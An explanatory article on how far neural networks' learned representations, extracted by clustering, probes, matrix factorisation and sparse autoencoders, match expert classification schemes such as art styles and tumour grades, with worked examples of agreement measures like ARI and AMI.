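# How far learned representations match expert taxonomies

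## Learned representations and expert classification schemes

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a caption. In the process, it computes long lists of numbers, and inputs with similar lists form groups that nobody defined in advance. Specialists classify many of the same things. Art historians assign paintings to styles, pathologists grade tumours, biologists name species and psychiatrists diagnose patients. Researchers study how closely a network's groups match the specialists' categories, and what agreement or disagreement reveals about either.

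The question of how far learned representations match expert taxonomies hardly arose while engineers chose the features themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how object recognition programs once depended on domain experts, who wrote rules for turning raw pixels into more useful quantities. From about 2010, deep networks learned useful features during training instead. The study of art went through the same change. According to *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026), early programs for recognising style used hand-made measurements such as colour histograms, and later ones learned their features from the images. Researchers have to examine these learned features to find out what they are.

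### From a picture to a list of numbers

A digital photograph of Johannes Vermeer's *The Milkmaid* consists of three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), so an image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. These are a poor basis for comparing paintings, because moving the camera slightly changes many of them even though the painting is the same.

A network transforms these numbers in a series of steps called layers. In the simplest case, a layer turns a list x into a new list h = f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each number in h is an activation, and it is large when the input contains the pattern that the corresponding weights pick out. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the final output has fewer errors. Current networks contain more elaborate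 layers, but these also turn lists of numbers into other lists. The activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer are its representation of that input, also called an embedding.

Text and DNA need an extra step because letters are not numbers. A program splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one in a table that the network learned in training. DNA goes through the same procedure, with single letters or short runs of A, C, G and T as the tokens. Later layers then adjust each token's list according to the tokens around it. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses both static embeddings, which come from the input table and give "bank" the same list in every sentence, and contextual embeddings, which come from later layers and can give "bank" different lists when it means a riverbank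 and when it means a lender. To get a single list for a whole sentence or gene, researchers often average the lists of its tokens.

A network therefore has a separate representation of a painting or a word at each layer, and the choice of layer can change the result. In Qwen3, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and writes text), Limpijankit and colleagues found that groupings tied to a particular style stood out more at later layers. Researchers can also make the comparison only with models whose activations they can read, so Shani and colleagues studied more than 40 language models but had to leave out closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude.

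Once two inputs are represented as lists of equal length, the distance between them can be calculated with ordinary geometry. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and computed (3, 1, 0) for *The Milkmaid*, (3, 2, 0) for another Dutch interior and (0, 1, 4) for an abstract canvas. The straight-line distance from *The Milkmaid* is 1 to the interior and 5 to the abstract. Many studies instead use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists and equals 1 when they point the same way. Its value here is about 0.96 for the interior and 0.08 for the abstract. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of activations.

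Such a distance can indicate similarity because everything after a given layer works only from that layer's list, and small differences in a list usually lead to small differences in the output. Training therefore tends to bring together inputs that call for the same output and separate those that call for different ones. The language model BERT, for example, learned by filling gaps in sentences, a task Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with "I like ____ sprouts", and words that fit the same gaps end up with similar lists. There is evidence that people would recognise the resulting groups. When Shani and colleagues used a clustering program to sort 1,049 everyday items by their embeddings, the clusters agreed with human categories better than chance in every model. However, the distance reflects similarity for the purposes of the training task, so two paintings may lie close together because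 they share a style or because the same museum photographed both under the same lamps.

Many of the networks in this field are foundation models, a term that Bommasani and colleagues introduced for models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, adds self-supervision to the definition, which originally treated it as usual rather than necessary. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of raw data, so nobody has to label it. A foundation model might handle photographs of paintings even though nobody built it for art history, which makes its groupings interesting to compare with expert classifications.

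### What expert schemes rest on

An expert taxonomy is a classification scheme that specialists in a field maintain and use, and an expert category is one class in it, such as Baroque. Schemes differ considerably in what they are based on. Bacterial species are meant to follow descent, which biologists now infer largely from genomes. The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by how far the tumour's glands have lost their normal arrangement, and it became established because the grades predict how patients fare. Psychiatric diagnoses are based mostly on symptoms, since most disorders have no laboratory test.

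Art styles are harder to define. The Getty, an art institution in Los Angeles, publishes cataloguing rules for museums and archives. Under its *Styles/Periods/Groups/Movements* rules, a style term can refer to visual appearance (Mannerist), a technique (Black-figure vases), an emperor's reign (Hadrianic), a culture (Chokwe) or partly to a subject (the Scythian Animal Style). An object can have two terms. According to the rules, the definitions of Mannerist, Rococo and Romantic are still disputed, and a style is distinct from a period. Their example is furniture made for Madame du Barry's house at Louveciennes, which dates from the Louis XVI period but is in the Louis XV style.

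A single painting, such as Vermeer's *The Milkmaid*, can be grouped in many ways. ColourLex's *Johannes Vermeer, The Milkmaid*, a page about the painting's pigments, classifies it as Baroque. Rijksmuseum's *The Milkmaid* lists its medium as oil on canvas, which groups it with Monet's water lilies. CODART's *The Milkmaid*, from a network of curators of Dutch and Flemish art, describes it as a genre painting, a scene of everyday life. Europeana's *The Milkmaid* indexes the subject more finely, with six codes from Iconclass, a classification of what pictures depict. Both the Rijksmuseum's date of about 1660 and the 1657–58 that the curator Walter Liedtke gives in Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Johannes Vermeer (1632–1675) and The Milkmaid* place the painting in the seventeenth century.

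Works that belong together in one of these groupings can be separated in another. Liedtke's essay compares the painting with Lucas van Leyden's 1510 engraving of a milkmaid, which has the same subject but a different medium and century. A network that placed the two together would have found a connection that art historians take seriously, but it would still score lower on a test against style labels. A low score against one scheme can therefore mean that the network sorts by another. To interpret such a score, it helps to know which of an object's classifications the researchers chose and why.

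### Lists, trees and typical examples

The simplest scheme is a flat list. For one of their experiments, Limpijankit and colleagues used five styles from WikiArt, an online collection: Baroque, Northern Renaissance, Realism, Rococo and Romanticism. The list doesn't show which styles are closer to each other, so a model that mistakes a Baroque picture for Rococo makes one error, the same as if it had mistaken the picture for Realism.

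*Principles of Categorization*, by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1978), defines a taxonomy as a system that relates categories by class inclusion, so that each category sits wholly inside one larger category, forming a tree. A taxonomy has a vertical dimension, along which collie, dog, mammal and animal differ in how much they include, and a horizontal one, which separates dog from cat or chair. Rosch's standard example is the Linnaean system for animals. Art history also has a tree, the Art & Architecture Thesaurus. Its editors apply what Getty's *Hierarchical Relationships* calls the "all-some test": all houses are dwellings, but only some dwellings are houses, so "houses" belongs under "dwellings".

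That thesaurus, as reproduced in Columbia University's *Baroque* and *Rococo*, places the two styles under the same parent, Renaissance-Baroque. Confusing them is therefore a smaller error than confusing more distant styles, a difference the flat list does not capture. The thesaurus departs from Rosch's definition in one respect, since it lets a concept have more than one parent. It also keeps different grounds of classification apart, with styles in one of its eight main divisions and materials in another. It has no entry for "Baroque cathedrals", so a cataloguer has to combine a style term with a building term, as Getty's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Similarly, *The Milkmaid* has one place among the styles and another among the materials, so a comparison with the art-historical tree has to specify which branch it uses.

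Schemes also differ in how an item qualifies for a category. On the classical view in psychology, a category such as "triangle" has defining conditions, and anything that meets them is a full member. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Mervis tested how far this holds for everyday categories. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of objects from six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with 20 objects in each. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even a shared attribute did not always distinguish the category. "You eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of many other things. Members of a category were linked by a set of overlapping attributes, each shared by many members, though few or none had them all. The objects that shared the most attributes with other members were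 also the ones people had rated as the best examples.

Prototype theory grew out of such findings. It holds that people organise a category around its clearest cases, so that a robin belongs to the category of birds more fully than a penguin does. Researchers can measure typicality, or how good an example of its category an item is, and compare it with distances in a network. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes rival theories. In exemplar theories, people compare a new item with particular remembered ones. In other accounts, a category works like a small causal theory of why its features go together. The dispute continues, and Orenstein (2026), in *Rethinking how our brains use categories to make sense of the world*, reports on a review by Earl Miller and Lisa Feldman Barrett, who reject the idea that the brain checks its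 input against a fixed prototype. Lupyan also reports that people rate an equilateral triangle as a more typical triangle than a lopsided one, although both fit the definition equally well, so graded judgements do not show that a category lacks a definition.

Expert categories fall between the two kinds. For bacteria, a common rule of thumb puts two genomes in one species if they match at about 95 per cent of the positions they share. Psychiatry has explicit criteria that work rather like a family resemblance. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, so two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. Baroque comes closest to Rosch's account. The thesaurus note reprinted in Te Papa's *Baroque* gives a place and rough dates, western Europe and the Americas from about 1590 to 1750, but describes the look of the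 works through tendencies, such as an emphasis on spectacle and strong contrasts of light and dark. *The Milkmaid* falls well within the dates but seems a less typical member in its look, because it shows a bright, quiet room in which, as the Rijksmuseum remarks, only the milk moves. It would not be an obvious error for a network to place it at the edge of the Baroque group.

### How a scheme reaches a model

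What a match means depends on whether the training data included the scheme's categories as labels, as words, or not at all.

The most direct way to make a network represent artistic styles is to train it on labels. Researchers show it thousands of paintings, each with a style name, and adjust the weights until it returns the right name. This training forces the later layers to separate the styles, so finding the styles there shows little more than that the training succeeded. It is more informative to test whether the separation holds for paintings and collections that were absent from the training set, and to look for structure that the labels did not contain. A flat list of styles does not indicate which ones are related, so if the network places Baroque nearer to Rococo than to Realism, it learned that from the paintings.

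The influence of words in captions and texts is harder to see. CLIP, which Bommasani and colleagues count among the foundation models, learned from images paired with text from the internet. Training moved each image's representation towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. If the captions of two pictures both mention the Dutch Baroque, the pictures' representations move closer together, although nobody set out to teach the model a style. In the models that Limpijankit and colleagues examined, words also enter when the model answers a question. The researchers asked each model to pick one of five style names and recorded its representation as it began to write the name. That representation partly reflects a word such as "Baroque" as well as the painting. The agreement may therefore come from what art historians have written, and less from the paint than it appears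 to. This does not make the match spurious, since people also learn categories such as "marsupial" mainly through language, as Lupyan points out.

In the remaining case, the network gets only raw data. An image model learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and a DNA model learns to predict missing letters. If the expert categories appear here, the data must contain regularities strong enough to produce them without labels. Rosch gave a reason to expect this for ordinary objects. Certain attributes tend to occur together, as wings do with feathers far more often than with fur, and good categories follow these groupings. The expectation is weaker for expert schemes and varies by field. Biologists derive bacterial species from genomes, so a DNA model is trained on much the same evidence the experts use, and agreement between them is less surprising than it may look. Gleason grades, however,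 are accepted because of how patients fared years later, which a microscope slide doesn't show. Similarly, the style of du Barry's furniture is visible, but its date has to be found in archives.

In practice it can be hard to tell which case applies. Researchers who train a network on a large part of the internet can hardly guarantee that the word "Baroque" never appeared beside a Vermeer. Even a network trained on images alone depends on people who decided what to photograph and which collections to include. Testing can also introduce labels. A common test uses a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a category from the network's representations, without changing them. Fine-tuning, in which researchers continue to train the network itself on the labelled examples, does change the representations, so a match found afterwards is again with something the network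 was taught.

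## How categories are extracted from a model

A network represents each painting as a list of numbers, which doesn't mark where one group of paintings ends and the next begins. Researchers therefore have to construct categories from these representations before comparing them with an expert scheme, and the resulting categories depend partly on the method used.

A single activation often responds to several unrelated properties, so the simplest method, treating each activation as a category, is unreliable. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that one activation in a model trained on microscope slides was higher for larger cells, for purple backgrounds and for cells that were not elongated. Researchers prefer learned concepts to be monosemantic, meaning that the strongest examples of each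 share one recognisable meaning, and look for such concepts in clusters, directions and larger regions of the representation.

### Clustering

In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and a program places k centres among the representations, usually at random. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. The toy representations in the previous section were (3, 1, 0) for *The Milkmaid*, (3, 2, 0) for another Dutch interior and (0, 1, 4) for an abstract canvas. With k = 2, the interiors form one group centred on (3, 1.5, 0), and the abstract canvas forms the other. *ACE*, a method for explaining image classifiers, treats the centre of each such cluster as a concept, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025).

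K-means produces a flat list of groups, which is easy to compare with a flat list of styles. But it puts every item in exactly one group, so *The Milkmaid* cannot be in one group for its light and another for its subject. It also works best when the groups are compact and similar in size, and it tends to split long or ring-shaped groups. It returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the model separates the paintings that way. A different random start may also produce different groups.

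### Probes and concept vectors

A probe starts from a category experts already use, such as Baroque painting. Researchers collect the model's representations of Baroque and non-Baroque paintings, then fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the Baroque paintings and near 0 for the rest. Here h is a painting's representation, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

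The weights w point in a direction in the space of representations, and p is higher for paintings whose representations lie further along it. Researchers call this direction a concept activation vector when they treat it as the model's version of the concept. A technique called TCAV measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in the representation along that direction. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) contrasts TCAV with concept bottleneck models, whose builders choose a set of concepts beforehand and make the network derive its answer from those alone.

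A linear probe uses a flat boundary to separate a category from everything else, so it would miss a category that surrounds another like a shell, even if the two didn't overlap in the network's representation. A probe that successfully identifies Baroque paintings shows that the representation contains enough information to do so, but not that the network's output depends on that information.

### Matrix factorisation

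Suppose researchers place the representations of n images side by side as the columns of a table Z. Matrix factorisation approximates this table as a product of two others, Z ≈ UV. Each of the K columns of U is a concept, in the form of a direction, and each column of V lists how much of every concept one image contains. Limpijankit and colleagues used a version called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) in their study of artistic style. It chooses U and V to minimise

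‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, where V ≥ 0 and no column of U is longer than 1.

The first term is the total squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the entries of V multiplied by a number λ. A larger λ drives more of these entries to zero, which leaves each image with fewer concepts. Without the limit on the columns of U, the program could reduce this penalty by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller. Because V has no negative entries, an image cannot contain a negative amount of a concept. The name includes "semi" because U may have negative entries. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation requires a Z with no negative entries, but many layers produce negative values.

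*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that k-means fits the same scheme, with each column of V having a single nonzero entry that marks the item's cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, is at the other extreme because nearly every item gets some amount of every direction, possibly a negative one. Nonnegative factorisation falls in between. For example, *The Milkmaid* could have a large amount of "domestic interior", a smaller amount of "light from a window" and none of most other concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) concludes that unsupervised methods of this kind differ only in their constraints.

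The method assumes that concepts are directions and that a representation is roughly their sum. It tends to miss rare concepts when K is small, because a pattern found in only a handful of images adds little to the total error. The researchers' expectations also affect the result. Semi-NMF gave Limpijankit and colleagues many tiny nonzero values, so they counted a concept as present only if its value was above the 90th percentile of the nonzero values. They chose this threshold because it left two or three concepts per small patch of a painting, which seemed reasonable.

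### Sparse autoencoders

Programs for k-means and matrix factorisation usually work on the whole table at once, which becomes impractical for very large collections, as *Archetypal SAE* (2025) points out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a similar decomposition from one batch of data after another. It is a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. They used the TopK design, which has an encoder and a decoder:

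a = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Da + b

Here x is the representation, b is a learned offset, and the table E turns x − b into one score per feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a column of D, and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

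For example, suppose a painting has x = (5, 3, 2), with an offset b = (1, 1, 1) and k = 2. The dictionary has four features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, −0.8), and for simplicity the encoder uses the same directions.

1. Subtracting the offset gives (4, 2, 1).
2. The encoder computes the four scores 4, 2, 1 and 0.4. The last of these is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.
3. TopK keeps the two largest, so a = (4, 2, 0, 0).
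4. The decoder computes 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 1) = (5, 3, 1).

The reconstruction is right in the first two positions and off by 1 in the third, so the squared error is 1. If the first feature responded to domestic interiors and the second to light from a window, the SAE would have described the painting as a mixture of the two. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies the same steps to a vision foundation model, but also sets negative scores to zero before the selection. A ReLU SAE instead keeps all positive scores and adds a penalty λ‖a‖₁ to the error, as in matrix factorisation, so the number of active features varies between inputs.

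Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of the features in large SAEs stopped responding to any input when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest SAE.

An SAE's design also affects which concepts it can recover. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out how concepts must be arranged for each design to recover them. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that one such boundary can isolate. In a TopK SAE the features compete, which allows more complicated boundaries as long as the concepts differ in angle. But a TopK SAE uses the same number of active features for every input, whether it is a patch of blank sky or a crowded battle scene. In experiments on artificial data and on real models, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. Some newer SAEs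 relax the fixed number. The one that Zafeiriou and colleagues trained on prostate tissue has 2,048 features, of which 48 are active on average, and the number varies between pieces of tissue.

### Subspaces and curved manifolds

Some concepts do not fit along a single direction. The days of the week form a cycle, in which Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. A network can represent them in a subspace, a flat region spanned by several directions, where the days may lie on a ring. Researchers call a curved line or surface like this a manifold.

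Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for manifolds in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They filled template sentences with different days, years, temperatures or colours, recorded the activations at one layer, and used PCA to find the few directions along which the activations varied most. The days formed a ring, and the colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the ring, which PCA alone could not show.

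The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer. The SAEs preserved the manifolds but broke them into pieces. On the manifold of years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others covered a decade. Someone who examined these features one at a time would get a list of separate categories where the model has a continuum. Expert schemes often divide a continuum too, and pathologists frequently disagree about tissue near the border between two Gleason patterns. If SAE features split such tissue into groups, the borders between the groups may come from the SAE.

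Template sentences work only for a continuum that someone has thought of. To find others, Bhalla and colleagues grouped SAE features by how often they were active together and how strictly they excluded each other. This recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour, and one nobody had looked for, which tracked how uncertain measurements were in scientific text. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions failed. The researchers consider their method a workaround, because many features respond to several things and blur the groups. The search for the tree of life in Evo 2, a DNA model, also relies on the idea of a manifold.

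### Known and unknown categories

Probes, concept bottlenecks and template sentences are supervised methods. Researchers supply a category and test whether the model represents it, so a probe for Baroque cannot find a style that art historians have never described. Clustering, matrix factorisation and SAEs need no labels, so they may produce categories that cut across the expert scheme or lie outside it. Some of these categories are of no interest to experts. For example, several of the SAE features that Le and colleagues examined responded to blur, tissue folds or surgical ink.

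Unsupervised methods can also fail to isolate a category that a probe would find. *Position* (2025) acknowledges that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance, but argues that their real use is discovering unknown concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also favours them over probes for discovery, because probes need labelled concepts.

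Researchers can combine SAEs with labelled data. Gao and colleagues took 61 sets of labelled examples and fitted a probe to one SAE feature at a time, to see whether any single feature matched the label. The SAE had been trained without labels, so a match would mean that the category had emerged on its own. They cautioned that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Zafeiriou and colleagues instead continued to train their SAE on outlines that pathologists had drawn around structures in prostate tissue. Afterwards, 69 of the 2,048 features had names from the pathologists' vocabulary. These names are more reliable than ones added later, but the 69 features no longer show what the SAE would have found without the pathologists.

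### How a learned concept gets its name

Without such training, an SAE returns numbered features, and someone has to work out what each one means, usually by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly. Feature 1736 in the SAE of Le and colleagues was most active on images full of plasma cells, a type of immune cell, and its activation had a correlation of 0.7 with a computed count of those cells. Limpijankit and colleagues showed art historians the 24 patches that most strongly activated each concept and asked for a label. Experts then make the judgement, but they see only the strongest activations, and a concept may respond to something else at lower levels. Labelling features this way is also slow for a dictionary with thousands of them.

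A language model can write the labels much faster. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had one describe each feature of an SAE from text that activated it. They tested whether the description, such as "adverbs that express frequency", helped to distinguish 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1. Such scores can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well on an earlier test because it covered every case in which the feature was active, even though it also covered many in which the feature was inactive. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that in earlier work, automatic descriptions looked plausible even for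 networks with random weights.

There is another option for images, because models such as CLIP represent them in the same space as text. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) extracts features from CLIP with an SAE and names them by comparing their directions with the embeddings of a large vocabulary. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, use a vocabulary directly as the dictionary. Their method, SCOPE, explains in words how a classifier tells one kind of tumour from another. It uses 989 terms for visible features of tissue, taken from the captions of educational pathology videos. The researchers removed diagnoses such as "carcinoma" so that the explanation could not repeat the answer.

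They tested term scoring separately, on 200 terms relevant to kidney tissue. For each term, they collected 200 images whose captions contained it and 200 whose captions did not, and used a language model to confirm that the feature was visible where the caption mentioned it. An image-text model trained on pathology then scored every image against every term by cosine similarity. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the feature scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

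The right term, or the best of its synonyms, reached a mean AUROC of 0.731, but many wrong terms also scored well on the same images. For each feature, an average of 83 terms in the list reached at least 0.65, and for 63 of the 200 features, more than 100 did. "Clear cytoplasm" was among the easier cases, with an AUROC above 0.88. On those images, the related term "clear cell" also scored highly, but so did "clear nucleus", which means something else. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a term is the right name.

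SCOPE addresses this with a sparse decomposition called SpLiCE, which finds amounts u ≥ 0 that minimise ‖Cu − x‖² + 2λ‖u‖₁. This is the objective of matrix factorisation for a single image, except that the directions in C are the fixed embeddings of the terms. The terms are fitted together, so once "clear cytoplasm" accounts for part of the image, adding "clear nucleus" improves the fit very little. The average number of terms that reached 0.65 fell from 83 to 1.9, but the mean AUROC of the right term also fell, to 0.582, which is not far above chance.

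The trade was still worthwhile for whole slides, where SCOPE pools thousands of small images. Lazard and colleagues compared its explanations of 11 tumour classes with descriptions that a pathologist had approved. They used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of claims that were correct with the share of expected features that were covered. SCOPE averaged 0.50, a pipeline with cosine scoring 0.11, and randomly chosen terms 0.09. With two other image-text models for pathology, SCOPE's score dropped to 0.27 and 0.22, although the classifiers built on them still worked well, so the names depend heavily on the model that supplies them. They also depend on the vocabulary, because adding expected terms that were missing from it raised the score by 0.05 on average. A fixed vocabulary thus brings back a limit of supervised methods, since it allows new combinations of the experts'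 terms but no new terms.

### Different runs, different features

The extracted features can change from run to run, even with the same model, dataset and method. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia, a small language model, with the same data in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired up the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single run misses concepts that people would recognise. ReLU SAEs had more features in common across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

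Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and got a milder result, partly because they compared only the decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing these unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Yet as a group they spanned much the same subspace in every run, which suggests that the SAEs were dividing the same region in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues expect this wherever a concept lies on a manifold, because a manifold such as a ring can be divided in many equally good ways.

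*Archetypal SAE* proposed making SAEs more stable by tying the dictionary to the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) instead attributes the reported stability to runs that started from the same decoder, and to a measure that makes any features close to the average of the data look alike. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar performance is not enough to show stability either, since SAEs that function alike need not have the same features.

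The size of the dictionary also changes what the features are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members cannot be broken down further. When they inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had been incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so that feature was not atomic.

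Leask and colleagues explain why larger dictionaries tend to contain such compounds with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, so a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, which training rewards. Similarly, one SAE might have a single feature for Dutch Baroque interiors, while another has separate features for the style and the subject. Only the second would match an art historian's list of styles.

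"The model's categories" is therefore shorthand for the categories that one method, with particular settings, extracted from one layer. Paulo and Belrose call the features of an SAE a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. If an SAE has no feature for Baroque, a different seed or size might produce one, and a probe might find the style spread over several features. If one of many thousands of features matches Baroque, the match is stronger evidence when it recurs in other runs. Groups of features can be more consistent across runs than single ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues mapped each of six tissue structures by adding up the activations of several features, and five of the six maps kept their accuracy when the researchers repeated the work with newly trained SAEs.

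## How agreement is measured, and how far experts agree with one another

A model can agree with an expert scheme, such as one for styles of painting, in four ways. It may group the paintings as the experts do. It may place the categories at similar distances from one another, with Baroque nearer to Rococo than to Realism. It may arrange the categories in the same hierarchy. Or one of its learned concepts may pick out the same paintings as one expert category. A model can do any one of these without the others, so researchers measure them separately.

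### Comparing groups

Suppose experts sort eight paintings into two styles, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and a clustering program returns {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8} from a model's representations. The clusters have no names, so counting errors requires matching them with the styles first. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (Fränti, 2026) describes the usual method, which pairs clusters with styles one to one so that as many items as possible fall into matching groups. Here six of the eight paintings do, so the accuracy is 0.75.

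Some of those matches are luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected if both sides assigned labels at random, each as often as it actually did. Each label covers half of the paintings, so pₑ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5. Even this is generous, because the program chose the pairing that gave the most matches. If it did the same for random groupings of these sizes, their average accuracy would be 0.63.

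The Rand index needs no pairing, since it looks at every pair of paintings. Of the 28 pairs, the experts and the model both put 6 together and both keep 10 apart, so the index is 16/28, or 0.57. Fränti advises against using it. When there are many groups, most pairs are apart in both groupings, so the index is close to 1 for almost any reasonable result. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects it for chance:

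ARI = (T − AB/P) / (½(A + B) − AB/P)

P is the number of pairs, A is the number that the experts group together, B is the number that the model groups together, and T is the number that both group together. AB/P is the value of T expected by chance. With P = 28, A = B = 12 and T = 6, the ARI is only 0.125. Two misplaced paintings lower the ARI this much because each had three companions in its style, so the model separates half of the pairs that the experts keep together. The ARI is also a form of kappa. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities*, a 2014 paper, explains that pair-counting measures become equivalent to indices of agreement between raters once they are corrected for chance. If two raters judged whether each of the 28 pairs belonged together and got these results, their Cohen's kappa would also be 0.125.

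Adjusted mutual information (AMI) is based on how well one grouping predicts the other. The two styles are equally common, so someone guessing the style of a painting faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning that the painting is in {1, 2, 3, 5} reduces this to 0.81 bits, because three of those four paintings share a style. The reduction, 0.19 bits, is the mutual information:

MI = H(E) − H(E|M), where H(E) = −Σ p log₂ p.

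H(E) is the entropy of the expert grouping, p is the share of paintings in each style, and H(E|M) is the average uncertainty left once the model's group is known. Random groupings of the same sizes would give 0.11 bits on average. AMI subtracts this expected value, E[MI]:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½(H(E) + H(M)) − E[MI])

The result is 0.08. Normalised mutual information (NMI) leaves out the correction and is 0.19 here. It tends to be too high when there are many groups. Fränti gives an example in which 18 of 100 clusters are in the wrong place but the NMI is still 0.96.

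The two adjusted measures, AMI and ARI, can rank models differently. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with 150 items in three equal groups. One clustering reproduces one group exactly but misplaces 12 items between the other two, while another misplaces only 10 items, spread over all three. AMI is higher for the first clustering (0.77 versus 0.74), but ARI is higher for the second (0.81 versus 0.79). Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when the sizes are uneven and some groups are small. Many expert schemes have a few common categories and many rare ones, which is a reason to prefer AMI for them.

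Both corrections also depend on how chance is defined. The standard definition compares the model with random groupings that have the same group sizes. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) considers two alternatives: random groupings with the same number of groups, and random groupings of any kind. For the eight paintings, the ARI rises from 0.125 to 0.14 under the first alternative and falls to −0.28 under the second. The standard definition does not quite suit k-means, which fixes the number of groups but not their sizes.

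### Finer groups

Now suppose the model keeps {5, 6, 7, 8} together but splits the other style into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Each cluster is pure because it contains only one style, but the ARI is about 0.70 because the model separates four pairs that the experts put together. If the model also splits {5, 6, 7, 8} in half, the ARI drops to 0.36.

Two further measures help distinguish splitting from mixing. Homogeneity, 1 − H(E|M)/H(E), is 1 when each cluster contains items from only one expert category. Completeness, 1 − H(M|E)/H(M), is 1 when all items in each expert category fall in a single cluster.

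| Model's groups | Homogeneity | Completeness | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,5} {4,6,7,8} | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
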